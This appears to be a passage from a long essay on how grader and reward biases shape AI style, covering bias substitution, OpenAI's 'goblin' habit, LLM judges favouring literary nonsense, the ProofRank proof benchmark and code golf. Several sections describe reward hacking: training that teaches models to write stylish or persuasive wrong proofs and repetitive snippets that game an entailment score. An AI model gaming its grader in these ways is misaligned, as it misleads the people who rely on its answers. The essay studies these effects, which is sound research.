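Reinforcement learning can go further. In *Reward Bias Substitution*'s formula for the optimal result, training multiplies each output's probability by e^(score/β), up to a constant, where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose two outputs are equally good and equally likely at first, but one has one more standard deviation of style and so scores 0.5 higher. If β is 0.1, the trained model writes the more stylish one e⁵ ≈ 148 times as often. Real training stops well short of this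 optimum but moves in the same direction.

### When an output is either valid or not

A proof is either valid or invalid, so in this example a valid output earns 1 point and an invalid one earns 0, and each standard deviation of style again adds half a point. An invalid output beats a valid one only if its style is more than 2 standard deviations better. When half of the model's outputs are valid, style rarely changes whether the winner is valid, and the highest-scoring of 16 outputs is valid 98% of the time.

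On a harder problem, where only one output in ten is valid, at least one of the 16 outputs is valid in 81% of cases, but the one the grader picks is valid in only 61%. So in about a quarter of the cases where the model produced a valid answer, the grader picks a stylish invalid one instead. A perfect correctness filter would prevent this.

In the remaining 19% of cases, all 16 outputs are wrong, and the biased grader keeps the most stylish one. This matters for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each output relative to others written for the same prompt. If every attempt at a proof fails, Lean gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from them, but a grader with a style bias still ranks them, so the model learns to write the more stylish kind of wrong answer.

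Training on human approval could make wrong answers more persuasive in the same way. A person who can't find the error in a proof can still judge how convincing it is, and training on that judgment rewards convincing errors. This can happen without any intention to deceive. The problem should be worst on hard questions, where more answers are wrong and people have the most trouble checking them.

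### Explanations that read well

Developers have no equivalent of Lean for explanations in ordinary language. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) studied models that explain the answers to multiple-choice questions from university courses in biology, law and medicine. They first trained three open models on 13,211 explanations written by undergraduates. The models learned to write fluently and confidently, but their explanations often failed to support the answer.

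To measure this, the researchers used a small network to estimate the probability that an explanation implies (*entails*) the correct answer. The models' average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.39 across models and courses.

Bao and colleagues argue that ordinary preference data would not fix the problem, because of verbosity bias. In their test, GPT-4o-mini chose a wordy model trained only on the students' explanations over a more concise and, by their measure, more logical one 69% of the time. So they built their own preference data. In the simpler version of their method, a candidate explanation's score is the average of its entailment score and a quality score from another language model. The model then trains on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring explanations.

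Entailment rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and course. LLaMA-2-13B, the oldest of the three models, improved on every course, rising from 0.06 to 0.32 on one of the biology courses. Qwen3-8B improved on only two courses, and its score on the law course fell from 0.32 to 0.23.

Entailment is a proxy too, and an easy one to exploit, since an explanation that repeats the answer implies it. Bao and colleagues report that models trained on entailment alone learn to write short, repetitive snippets, so they combine two scores. The combination didn't always help. In the biology course where LLaMA improved so much, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.20 to 0.18 when trained on both scores, and to 0.14 when trained on either one alone.

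Their evidence about the judge is also mixed. GPT-4o-mini preferred its own longer explanations to those of their Qwen model 95% of the time, which they attribute to a bias towards length. But it may have favoured its own writing, or its explanations may have been better. The same judge also chose their Qwen model over the version trained only on students' explanations 95% of the time, so its choices don't always go against their method. The experiments do show that an entailment score and an LLM judge can reward different explanations, so a model trained on one may score worse on the other.

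### When one bias replaces another

A developer who notices that a model has become wordy can deduct points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this correction may just shift the training pressure to another feature that the grader also rewards.

A grader's biases can partly cancel, as adding a second feature to the earlier calculation shows. Let the score be quality plus half the length plus half the confidence of an answer's tone. Long answers have more room for caveats, so suppose that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is then only 0.32 standard deviations above average in both length and confidence, because a long answer gains points for its length but tends to lose some for its caveats.

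If the developer removes length from the score, the winners' average confidence rises from 0.32 to 0.79 and their average quality falls slightly, from 1.61 to 1.58. The correction still seems to have worked, because the winners are now 0.47 standard deviations shorter than average. Their confidence rises because the grader has stopped rewarding the long answers that happened to be cautious, not because it rewards confidence more than before.

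The outcome depends on how the features are related. If length and confidence were independent, the same correction would raise quality from 1.44 to 1.58 and confidence only from 0.72 to 0.79. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls this kind of result a contaminated success, because the answers get better while another bias grows.

The paper tests the idea by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model from the Skywork family. The training reward was the reward model's score minus a length penalty of λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting. Without the penalty, the model's confidence and accuracy did not change. With it, the answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, but did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

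The comparison with λ = 0 is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, but it's less clear that the reward model's bias towards confidence was responsible. Caveats take up tokens, so a model under pressure to use fewer words may drop them even if its grader doesn't favour a confident tone. The penalty was also steep, since a 4-point lead in a Bradley–Terry model means a 98% chance of being preferred. But the three Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues tested all penalised uncertainty, so the grader probably contributed.

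Either way, the result suggests that rewarding short proofs is risky, because training could remove an honest caveat for its tone as well as its length.

Developers may not notice such a substitution, because they usually test a corrected grader on a fixed collection of answers. Training then leads the model to write answers unlike those in the collection, and the grader's scores for these new answers are the ones that matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on the fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it. An improvement in accuracy on fixed pairs, such as BiasReducer's, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained with the corrected grader will write better answers.

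The proof shows only that this kind of test can't certify corrections, not that most corrections fail. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had gone rather than moved. The paper recommends that developers use the corrected grader to train at least two starting models or select from their outputs, then measure length, confidence and sycophancy in the results as well as correctness.

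### A habit traced to its reward

Outsiders rarely learn which reward produced a particular habit in a model, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit in detail. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the investigation. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

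The numbers didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when the creatures became much more common. This time, OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Under this option, the model was instructed to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

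The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Its researchers used the coding agent Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The grader was supposed to reward playfulness, and creature metaphors apparently served as a proxy for it.

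Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI also describes how later training can reinforce such a habit. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as example answers for further training, and if those contain goblins, the model becomes more likely to mention goblins again. A search of GPT-5.5's example answers found many with the two words. Further investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

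OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

This is better evidence than most stories about a model's style, because OpenAI could inspect the reward. The evidence is weakest on how the goblins spread from one model to the next, since OpenAI doesn't describe training a second GPT-5.5 without the contaminated examples to see whether they disappeared. The harm was slight. OpenAI calls a single goblin "harmless, even charming", and people who chose Nerdy may have enjoyed them. The preference became misaligned mainly when it reached people who had asked for something else.

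The account explains where the habit came from, but not exactly what the model learned. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog illustrates this difficulty with a programming example. Suppose researchers train a model to believe that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, over ordinary loops. If the model starts writing list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users want them, or the training may have brought them to mind. The goblins look more like a habit than an attempt to earn reward, because they also appeared where the Nerdy reward didn't apply.

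### Literary prose without sense

GPT-5 had a more elaborate stylistic habit whose cause is still uncertain. When the model was released in August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* praised one of its poems for metaphors such as "Kyoto's bell rolls evening down the hill" and described the older GPT-4o's version as more conventional. Some users liked the new style less. In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that odd word choices made its stories unreadable. In one story, a courier winks "like delivery guys do when they pretend they know your whole life".

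The same month, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, published details of an experiment on GPT's literary taste. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes a later version that tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched variations by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate them out of 10 for literary quality.

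The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features turned on. One of the most extreme passages, which included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", got a high rating. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' evaluation of it. This is more troubling than a strange preference in fiction, because decoration shouldn't affect whether an argument is judged sound.

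Heilig also noticed that GPT began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspects that OpenAI had modified it to recognise them. If so, later models could give those phrases lower scores without having better taste, and a fair test would need new phrases.

A different experiment suggests that fancy words alone don't raise language models' ratings much. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) damaged texts in several ways and had models rate them again. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the rating by only 0.41 points on average, whereas damaging the structure lowered it by 2.8 points and damaging the voice lowered it by 2.3.

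The two findings are compatible because Moëll simplified the wording of existing texts, while Heilig added to a very plain one. A good story keeps its structure and voice when its words become simpler, and Heilig's additions may have given three flat sentences something a model treats as a voice. Moëll also found that the models' stated reasons didn't always match their scores, so asking GPT why it scored the nonsense highly might not reveal the cause.

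Heilig tested how models judge prose, which doesn't explain why GPT-5 wrote as it did. One hypothesis is that OpenAI trained it using language models with the same bias as graders, so it learned to write what they rate highly instead of what people find coherent. The calculation at the start of this section shows that even a slight bias in such graders could have this effect. Heilig warns that the bias could pass from one version to the next as companies use models to judge each other's work. Heilig found that the bias persisted across versions, but this could also be because the versions learned from similar text.

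The user on OpenAI's forum suspected another cause, that GPT-5's *temperature* was too high. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, so a high setting could produce odd sentences in a story, but it wouldn't explain why a model gives nonsense a high rating when someone else wrote it. Both causes could be at work, since Nik Khah and Bahreini found that a model's writing and its judgments can change separately.

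Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in Heilig's research, doubts that the models' weakness is very different from human ones. People admire obscure writing too, but most would presumably not defend a passage after trying and failing to understand it. Shevlin still sees a practical danger where people do little to oversee AI's work, such as when academic journals use language models to review submissions. An author could then add impressive-sounding nonsense to a paper to get a better review.

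OpenAI could test the training hypothesis the same way it investigated the goblins, by taking GPT-5's outputs from reinforcement learning and checking whether the incoherent ones received higher rewards than plainer answers to the same prompt.

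## What models' written proofs look like and what elegance costs

Researchers can also study a model's style directly in the proofs it writes. Petrov and colleagues built a benchmark for this, ProofRank, which they published in May 2026 and revised in November. It has 382 high-school-level competition problems. Each problem has a known final answer, which makes wrong solutions easier to catch, but the models must also write a full proof.

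### Five measures of style

ProofRank measures five properties that may contribute to a proof's quality, rather than measuring elegance directly. The first is *conciseness*, which it judges by how much a proof can be shortened instead of by length, because some problems need long proofs. A language model shortens each proof as much as it can without changing the argument, and the *compressibility ratio* is the original word count divided by the shortened one. A 900-word proof that shrinks to 600 words has a ratio of 1.5, so it counts as more concise than a 600-word proof that shrinks to 300, which has a ratio of 2. Ratios within 10% of each other count as a tie.

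*Computational ease* is how well a proof avoids long algebra and case checks, and *cognitive simplicity* is how easy its ideas are to follow. An LLM judge assesses both by comparing two proofs of the same problem. To measure *diversity*, the researchers have each model write four proofs of a problem, then group the correct ones by technique. The score is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the correct proofs in each group. Four correct proofs by one technique score 0, while two by each of two techniques score log 2 ≈ 0.69. *Adaptivity* is a model's ability to solve a problem with a requested technique.

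Petrov and colleagues think adaptivity is the only rated trait with a better and a worse end. A high rating on any other trait describes a style, and whether that style is good depends on the reader. An expert may want a compressed proof and a beginner a detailed one. A long calculation is tedious to read but often more rigorous, because it is less likely to omit a small, necessary step. Simple ideas reach more readers but may be less original, and a model that varies its methods is less predictable.

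The ratings come from Bradley–Terry comparisons between pairs of models, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about 73% of the time. Two models are compared only on problems that both solved. A language model decides which proofs count as solutions by checking the final answer and then looking for missing steps. In a sample of 200 proofs, it was correct 93.5% of the time. Ten of its 13 mistakes were accepting a proof that left out an important step, so it is slightly too lenient about gaps.

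### Is the shorter proof the more elegant one?

To check their measures, the researchers had three of their own team and an outside expert compare pairs of proofs, and also asked which proof in each pair was more elegant. Agreement on elegance was 89% within the team but 73% between the team and the outsider, who judged only 22 pairs. (A preference against a tie counted as half an agreement.)

Proofs with less computation tended to be rated more elegant, with a correlation of 0.51. Some of that correlation comes from the instructions, which described heavy calculation as a mark of low elegance. Conciseness had almost no relationship with elegance. That could be partly because annotators agreed on which proof was more concise only 58% of the time, often because the two proofs were wordy in different places. Word count matched their judgments of which proof was wordier only 42% of the time.

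A longer proof can be more elegant than a shorter one, as a problem about rooks shows. The problem asks for the largest number of rooks that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that none attacks four others. A rook attacks only the nearest rook in each direction, so every rook must be the leftmost or rightmost in its row, or the highest or lowest in its column.

If a rook inside the border is the leftmost in its row, the border cell at the left end of that row must be empty, and the other directions work the same way. Different rooks correspond to different empty cells, since a row has only one leftmost rook. The border therefore has at least as many empty cells as there are rooks inside it, so the total number of rooks is at most the number of border cells, 4 × 2025 − 4 = 8,096. Filling the border with rooks reaches this bound.

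The model Step-3.5-Flash gave this argument in 653 words. Gemini 3 Flash reached the same bound in 526 words by defining several overlapping sets of rooks and counting the overlaps. Both annotators called Step-3.5-Flash's proof wordier but also more elegant and more insightful, whereas a grader that rewarded shortness would have picked Gemini's.

### How models write by default

Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. The model often restated the goal, defined steps in great detail and repeated the result before giving the final answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most concise. Its proofs were on average 1.43 times as long as needed, and it would be more concise than Gemini in about 99% of comparisons. The standard prompt encouraged some of the wordiness by requiring models to explain every step or lose marks, but all the models had the same prompt, so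 it doesn't explain the difference between them.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.89 with adaptivity, as expected, since an adaptive proof has to be correct. Its correlations with the other four measures were only 0.2 to 0.4, which could easily be chance with 13 models in the main comparison. The three most accurate models took the top rating on every measure except diversity. Among the less accurate models, though, accuracy was a poor predictor of how a model wrote.

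Petrov and colleagues also grouped the models' proofs and human solutions to the same problems by approach. On average, 24% of the correct model proofs used an approach found in none of the collected human solutions. In geometry, these were often calculations with coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers. The collection of human solutions is incomplete, so these approaches may not be new, but they are another sign that models have their own default styles.

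### The price of asking for brevity

The researchers then asked 11 of the models for more concise proofs, using a mild prompt and a strong one. In the mild prompt, they kept most of the standard instructions, including the rule against skipping computation steps, and asked for a proof as concise as possible while still correct. In the strong prompt, they put conciseness first and dropped most of the other instructions, including that rule.

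Both prompts made the proofs much more concise. Median accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points under the mild prompt and 10.9 under the strong one, because models skipped necessary steps or asserted them without proof. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Compressibility ratio by default | Accuracy by default | Change under mild prompt (points) | Change under strong prompt (points) |
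|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1.46 | 93.4% | −5.5 | −31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.93 | 86.3% | −0.1 | −9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.43 | 72.0% | −7.9 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.90 | 71.2% | −7.9 | −19.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.51 | 60.7% | +1.0 | −6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.39 | 29.8% | +3.9 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.64 | 29.3% | +2.7 | −0.2 |

How concise a model already was doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy it lost. GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were concise and had large losses, perhaps because they had little padding to cut before they reached the argument itself, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was wordy and still lost almost 20 points. The loss also doesn't depend only on how concise a proof becomes. Under the strong prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol gained almost the same number of conciseness points (1,791 and 1,807), but GPT-5.6-Sol lost more than three times as much accuracy.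 GPT-5.4 also became far more concise under the mild prompt with no measurable loss of accuracy, so a capable model can cut a great deal without breaking its proofs.

The figure for the strong prompt may exaggerate the harm. The standard instructions for checking for missing steps are to assume that a model doesn't know how to derive any step it skips, because its prompt forbade skipping. If the researchers kept these instructions for the strong prompt, which didn't forbid skipping, they marked some models down for omissions that an expert could fill in. The mild prompt did forbid it, so its 5.5 points are better evidence that models misjudge which steps a proof needs.

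Other requests about style reduce accuracy less. Median accuracy fell by 2.3 points with a request for lighter computation and by 1.8 with a request for easier ideas, but rose by 0.5 with a request for heavier computation. Individual models varied more widely, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 13.4 points whether the request was for more computation or less. Any extra instruction about style seems to have distracted that model.

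These results give a developer some reason to ask for less calculation rather than fewer words. In the human comparisons, less calculation was associated with elegance but conciseness wasn't. Asking for less calculation also had a smaller downside than asking for conciseness.

### When wrong proofs get the best ratings

These ratings all cover only proofs that passed the correctness filter. When Petrov and colleagues repeated the main comparison with every proof included, the five most accurate models lost points in 18 of their 20 ratings, and the other eight gained points in 26 of their 32. On computational ease, GPT-5.6-Sol lost 376 points, while Step-3.5-Flash gained 326 and took first place.

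A wrong proof can be very simple because it can skip the hard part of the problem. Step-3.5-Flash's failures were often high-level arguments that didn't work, and these beat correct proofs that did the necessary calculations. The spot check of the odd-number theorem would beat the induction for the same reason. The judge was asked only which proof was easier and gave a reasonable answer, so this could happen without anyone preferring invalid proofs.

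Checking only the final answer wasn't enough to fix the problem. Under that weaker filter, 50 of the 52 ratings differed from the main results in the same direction as with no filter, though usually by less. Gemini 3 Flash gained even more than with no filter, apparently because its simplest proofs reached the right answer without justifying it. Developers who rewarded elegance in training after checking only the answer could teach a model to leave out the justification.

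### Did elegance make Qwen less accurate?

Qwen3.5-397B appears to have sacrificed validity for elegance. It had the fourth-highest rating for computational ease, which Petrov and colleagues, after reading its proofs, attribute largely to a tendency to pursue more elegant ideas. In geometry, for example, it often avoided the brute-force calculations that most other models used. It also had the lowest accuracy of the 13 main models, 29.3%.

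However, the three models rated higher than Qwen for computational ease solved 72% to 93% of the problems, so a model can avoid heavy calculation without sacrificing accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast had lower ratings than Qwen (1260 and 990, against 1414) but were nearly as inaccurate.

The style prompts provide a more direct test. If pursuing elegance caused Qwen's errors, asking for heavier computation should have raised its accuracy and asking for lighter computation should have lowered it. Its style changed as requested both times, but its accuracy rose by 4.0 points in one case and 2.9 in the other, and both changes are small enough to be noise. These results don't support the idea that pursuing elegance caused the errors, but they aren't conclusive, because a prompt may change how a model writes more than how it looks for a solution.

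The proofs that pass the filter could also look elegant because Qwen is weak at long calculations, whether or not it prefers elegance. It may try both elegant and laborious approaches but make more mistakes in the laborious ones, so the filter removes more of them. To test this, researchers would have to compare the approaches in Qwen's failed and successful attempts.

### Correct proofs of research problems

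Competition problems are a limited guide to research, where nobody knows the answer in advance and a proof may be many pages long. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published.

The project released its first ten problems in February 2026. Kolda reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that two commercial models solved two of the ten in the team's own tests. Kolda had contributed one of those two problems. Both models solved it with a published technique that the human solution did not use, and neither cited the source. Companies and individuals then sent in their own attempts, some with human help. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of these solutions nearly impossible to check for correctness.

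The physicist Chad Orzel's *Beauty Is a Trap?* describes a talk about one of the correct solutions and reports that Nikhil Srivastava, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, was "repulsed" by the AI's proof. Srivastava and his students had restated the problem in terms of a different kind of mathematical object, after which the rest of their proof seemed inevitable. Each step of the AI's proof was valid and reasonable, but Srivastava could see no overall story that explained why anyone would take it, so a reader could check every line and still not know why the proof worked. Srivastava was comparing it with his own proof, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but his complaint is specific.

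Referees formally graded the later rounds. In the second, they rated each solution as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, according to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026). Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. For the third round, in October 2026, about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written each solution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

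Correctness improved faster than writing. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, which combines several commercial models, solved nine of the ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. But the organisers call the exposition "generally weak", and even ProofCouncil received negative average scores for a third of its responses. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

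The fault that repelled Srivastava was the lack of a guiding idea, which differs somewhat from poor exposition. An editor can repair a confusing account of a good idea, but clearer sentences won't give a proof a guiding idea it lacks. The published scores for exposition don't separate these two faults.

### The argument over insight

The argument became more heated on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems, of which 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so for most results readers can't see how the model arrived at its ideas.

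Some mathematicians complained that the proofs gave no insight. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had made a broader form of the complaint a month earlier. Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, discuss models that can carry out long calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but that struggle with intuition and the big picture. Litt considers an AI solution to a problem of Erdős about distances between points impressive, but argues that solving problems is only one part of mathematics.

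Other mathematicians did find ideas to admire in the October proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of the proofs "deeply creative". Both used a construction that Sauer had borrowed from another field and applied in unexpected places, and Sauer was stunned to see it in solutions to two such different problems. So not all AI proofs should be treated as brute force, though one expert's reaction to two solutions doesn't show how common creative proofs are.

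A proof without insight may have a better version that the model didn't find. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests looking for one by making the proof as small as possible relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A model that never introduces a useful definition may repeat the same pattern many times, and naming the pattern once would make the proof shorter and easier to follow. Proof-Refactor's solution to the Putnam problem about compact sets improved in this way when the system found two general lemmas.

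Letovsky allows that comprehensibility may involve more than size. The Lean proofs that ProofOptimizer shortened are a good reason to think it does, since some were tiny only because they left a huge search to the computer. Size relative to a library seems a better proxy for comprehensibility than raw length, but naming a search command in the library adds as little length as naming a deep theorem.

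People can also rewrite a model's proof. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the links that connect a network with the least total weight, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. The problem had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The model's version could evidently be simplified, but that doesn't show that the model preferred the more complicated version, since it may not have found the simpler one.

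### Elegance as a guide to finding proofs

Mathematicians use elegance to decide what to try, as well as to judge finished proofs. Balázs (2026), in *The Power of Beauty and Elegance*, argues that a sense of elegance guides people through a vast number of possible theorems and constructions, and that language models are very far from having a useful version of it. Balázs thinks they will struggle to search efficiently without one.

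Srivastava's talk included a possible counterexample. An AI system had solved another Erdős problem, probably number 1196, which has two obvious first steps. The more attractive one uses clever tricks and had led mathematicians into dead ends. The AI's proof skipped that step and used difficult, conventional techniques instead. Srivastava still found this proof more pleasing than the one that had repelled him. Orzel wonders whether a taste for elegance sometimes delays solutions, as McAllister's account of beauty in physics would predict for unfamiliar problems.

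A reader commenting on Orzel's post suggests that people may use elegance to guess which approaches will be quick to test, because they explore each approach slowly. A machine that can test approaches cheaply has less need to guess. The October release fits this explanation, since Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

Balázs wrote before that release, which weakens the argument as it applies to problems that someone has already posed. But OpenAI gave its model a list of about 4,000 such problems, so the release provides little evidence about whether a model can choose worthwhile questions for itself.

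### The first proof or the nicest?

In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026) replies that mathematicians have never rewarded beauty as much as the critics now suggest. A new proof can get someone a job, while a clearer explanation of an old one earns a compliment. Grant proposals promise new results, and mathematicians worry that rivals may publish first, not that colleagues can't follow their arguments. On this view, AI companies have taken the existing culture to its extreme.

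Zibrowius's reply is persuasive about jobs and grants, although the popularity of collections like *Proofs from THE BOOK* shows that mathematicians do value better proofs of known results. The reply also doesn't explain why mathematicians rewarded the first proof. When people had to do the proving, somebody nearly always understood a new proof, so rewarding the first proof also rewarded understanding. Given that history, the Fields medallists' complaint that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding makes sense, because a model can now earn the same reward with a proof that nobody understands.

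This makes it harder to say whether a model that produces valid but ugly proofs has a misaligned criterion. Such a model satisfies the preference that mathematicians have shown in their hiring and funding, but perhaps not the one they would endorse on reflection. Zibrowius suspects that the old priorities were wrong.

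## Code golf and the style of code that models write

Code golf rewards only the shortest working program, so a model that writes cryptic code for golfers is giving them what they asked for. There is reason to question the model's criterion only when the model writes the same kind of code for someone who has to read it.

### Golf on request

NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* (2025) describes a contest based on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Contestants wrote a Python program for each rule. In Kohei, Jokrasa and THUNDER THUNDER (2025), *Parallel Sampling & Rule-based Prompt Generation for Code Golf*, the team that came fourth explains the scoring. There were 400 tasks, and a correct program scored max(1, 2500 − length), with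 the length in bytes. (In ordinary English text, one character takes one byte.)

This formula rewards correctness far more than shortness. A correct 47-byte program scores 2,453. Cutting another 5 bytes adds 5 points, but breaking the program loses nearly all its points, so an untested cut is worth the risk only if it is at least about 99.8% likely to work. The reward that Gu and colleagues used for Lean proofs could favour bold edits that usually fail, but this formula almost never would.

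One of the puzzles shows what golf does to a program. The grid is black (0) with some cyan cells (8), and its bottom row is always black. The program has to move every cyan cell down one row and turn it red (2). A readable version takes 274 characters, including spaces and line breaks:

```python
def p(grid):
    cyan, red = 8, 2
    size = len(grid)
    output = [[0] * size for _ in range(size)]
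    for row in range(size - 1):
        for column in range(size):
            if grid[row][column] == cyan:
                output[row + 1][column] = red
    return output
```

A better idea is to take the black row from the bottom and put it at the top, which pushes every other row down by one. That version takes 121 characters:

```python
def p(grid):
    shifted = [grid[-1]] + grid[:-1]
    return [[2 if cell == 8 else 0 for cell in row] for row in shifted]
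```

Mao (2025), in *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop*, gives a 47-character version, which matched the best known length:

```python
p=lambda g:[[v%3for v in r]for r in[g.pop()]+g]
```

This uses the same idea about the bottom row, but saves the other 74 characters in ways that are useful only for golf. `v%3` is the remainder when v is divided by 3, which happens to be 2 for cyan (8) and 0 for black. To turn the cells yellow (4) instead, a programmer could change one digit in the 121-character version, but would need different arithmetic in the golfed one, because no division of 8 leaves a remainder of 4. `g.pop()` also deletes the bottom row of the caller's own grid, so a second call on the same grid returns an answer with a row missing. The code could still pass the contest's tests, but in a larger program this could be a serious bug.

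Most programmers would like the first cut, from 274 characters to 121, but only code golfers would like the second. Lean's library maintainers make a similar distinction when they warn against "overgolfing".

Golf can still reward ingenuity. On the contest's first puzzle, Mao's team reached 61 bytes with one loop over pairs of rows and another over pairs of cells. The best public solution saved 3 bytes by using a single expression for both loops. The function calls itself on each pair of rows in the grid, and this second call takes the smaller number in each pair of cells. Mao called the trick "absolutely mind-blowing". Mao found that near the limit, saving even a byte or two usually required a new approach.

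Other savings came from compression. Python can unpack and run compressed code, so Kohei and colleagues tried to minimise the compressed size instead of the length of the source. They asked the model for repetitive code with consistent names, because repetition compresses well. The organisers had hoped for concise programs "emphasizing robustness and simplicity" that could serve as reference solutions, but the scoring also rewarded compressed programs, which nobody can read without unpacking them first.

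The entrants found that models didn't golf by default. According to Kohei and colleagues, who ran their search on OpenAI's Codex, language models usually favour readability and explanation and struggle to golf without explicit instructions. So the team analysed each program's structure and used the results to give the model specific suggestions for shortening it. They also told the model to ignore the current program and start again. Most of the new attempts were worse, but a few used a different algorithm that small edits would never have produced. Mao, whose team came 19th and relied mainly on Google's Gemini, told the model to focus only on size, not efficiency or readability. The entrants were reporting impressions rather than measurements, but they wanted short programs and would have been glad to get them without asking.

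Models could golf fairly well when asked, even in early 2025. In *CodeGolf Bench*, Padwal (2025) gave nine models of that period 115 problems from the website code.golf, with ten attempts per problem in each of Python and C++. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and its best attempts had an average percentile of 70.97 among human solutions. A single attempt worked only 38% of the time in Python and 25% in C++. These models are now long out of date. The prompt always asked for the shortest program, so the results don't show how many more programs would have worked without that request.

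### Terse code nobody asked for

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025), published by OpenAI, reports that Cursor's team found that the model's code was high-quality but sometimes so terse that it was hard to read, with single-letter variable names "dominant". Its messages to users, however, were too wordy, with status updates and summaries that interrupted their work. In *GPT-5*, Cursor's post about the model, an employee also describes writing a rule to make its responses more concise.

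Cursor fixed the two faults separately. It set GPT-5's `verbosity` parameter to low, which shortened the messages, and added a prompt asking for more verbose output in the coding tools. The prompt, quoted by the blogger tomoima525 (2025), asks for clear names, comments where needed and straightforward control flow, and rules out "code-golf or overly clever one-liners" unless the user requests them. Kotha and colleagues report that the combination produced brief messages and much more readable code. They give no counts, so it isn't clear how often the original code was hard to read.

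This fits the definition of a misaligned criterion, though it is a mild case. GPT-5 could write clear code when prompted, but it tended to write code that its evaluators liked less. The evaluators would probably still prefer clear code on reflection, because Cursor shows each edit to the user for approval. A user who can't tell what `t` and `q` stand for may approve a mistake, so poor readability can eventually lead to invalid code too.

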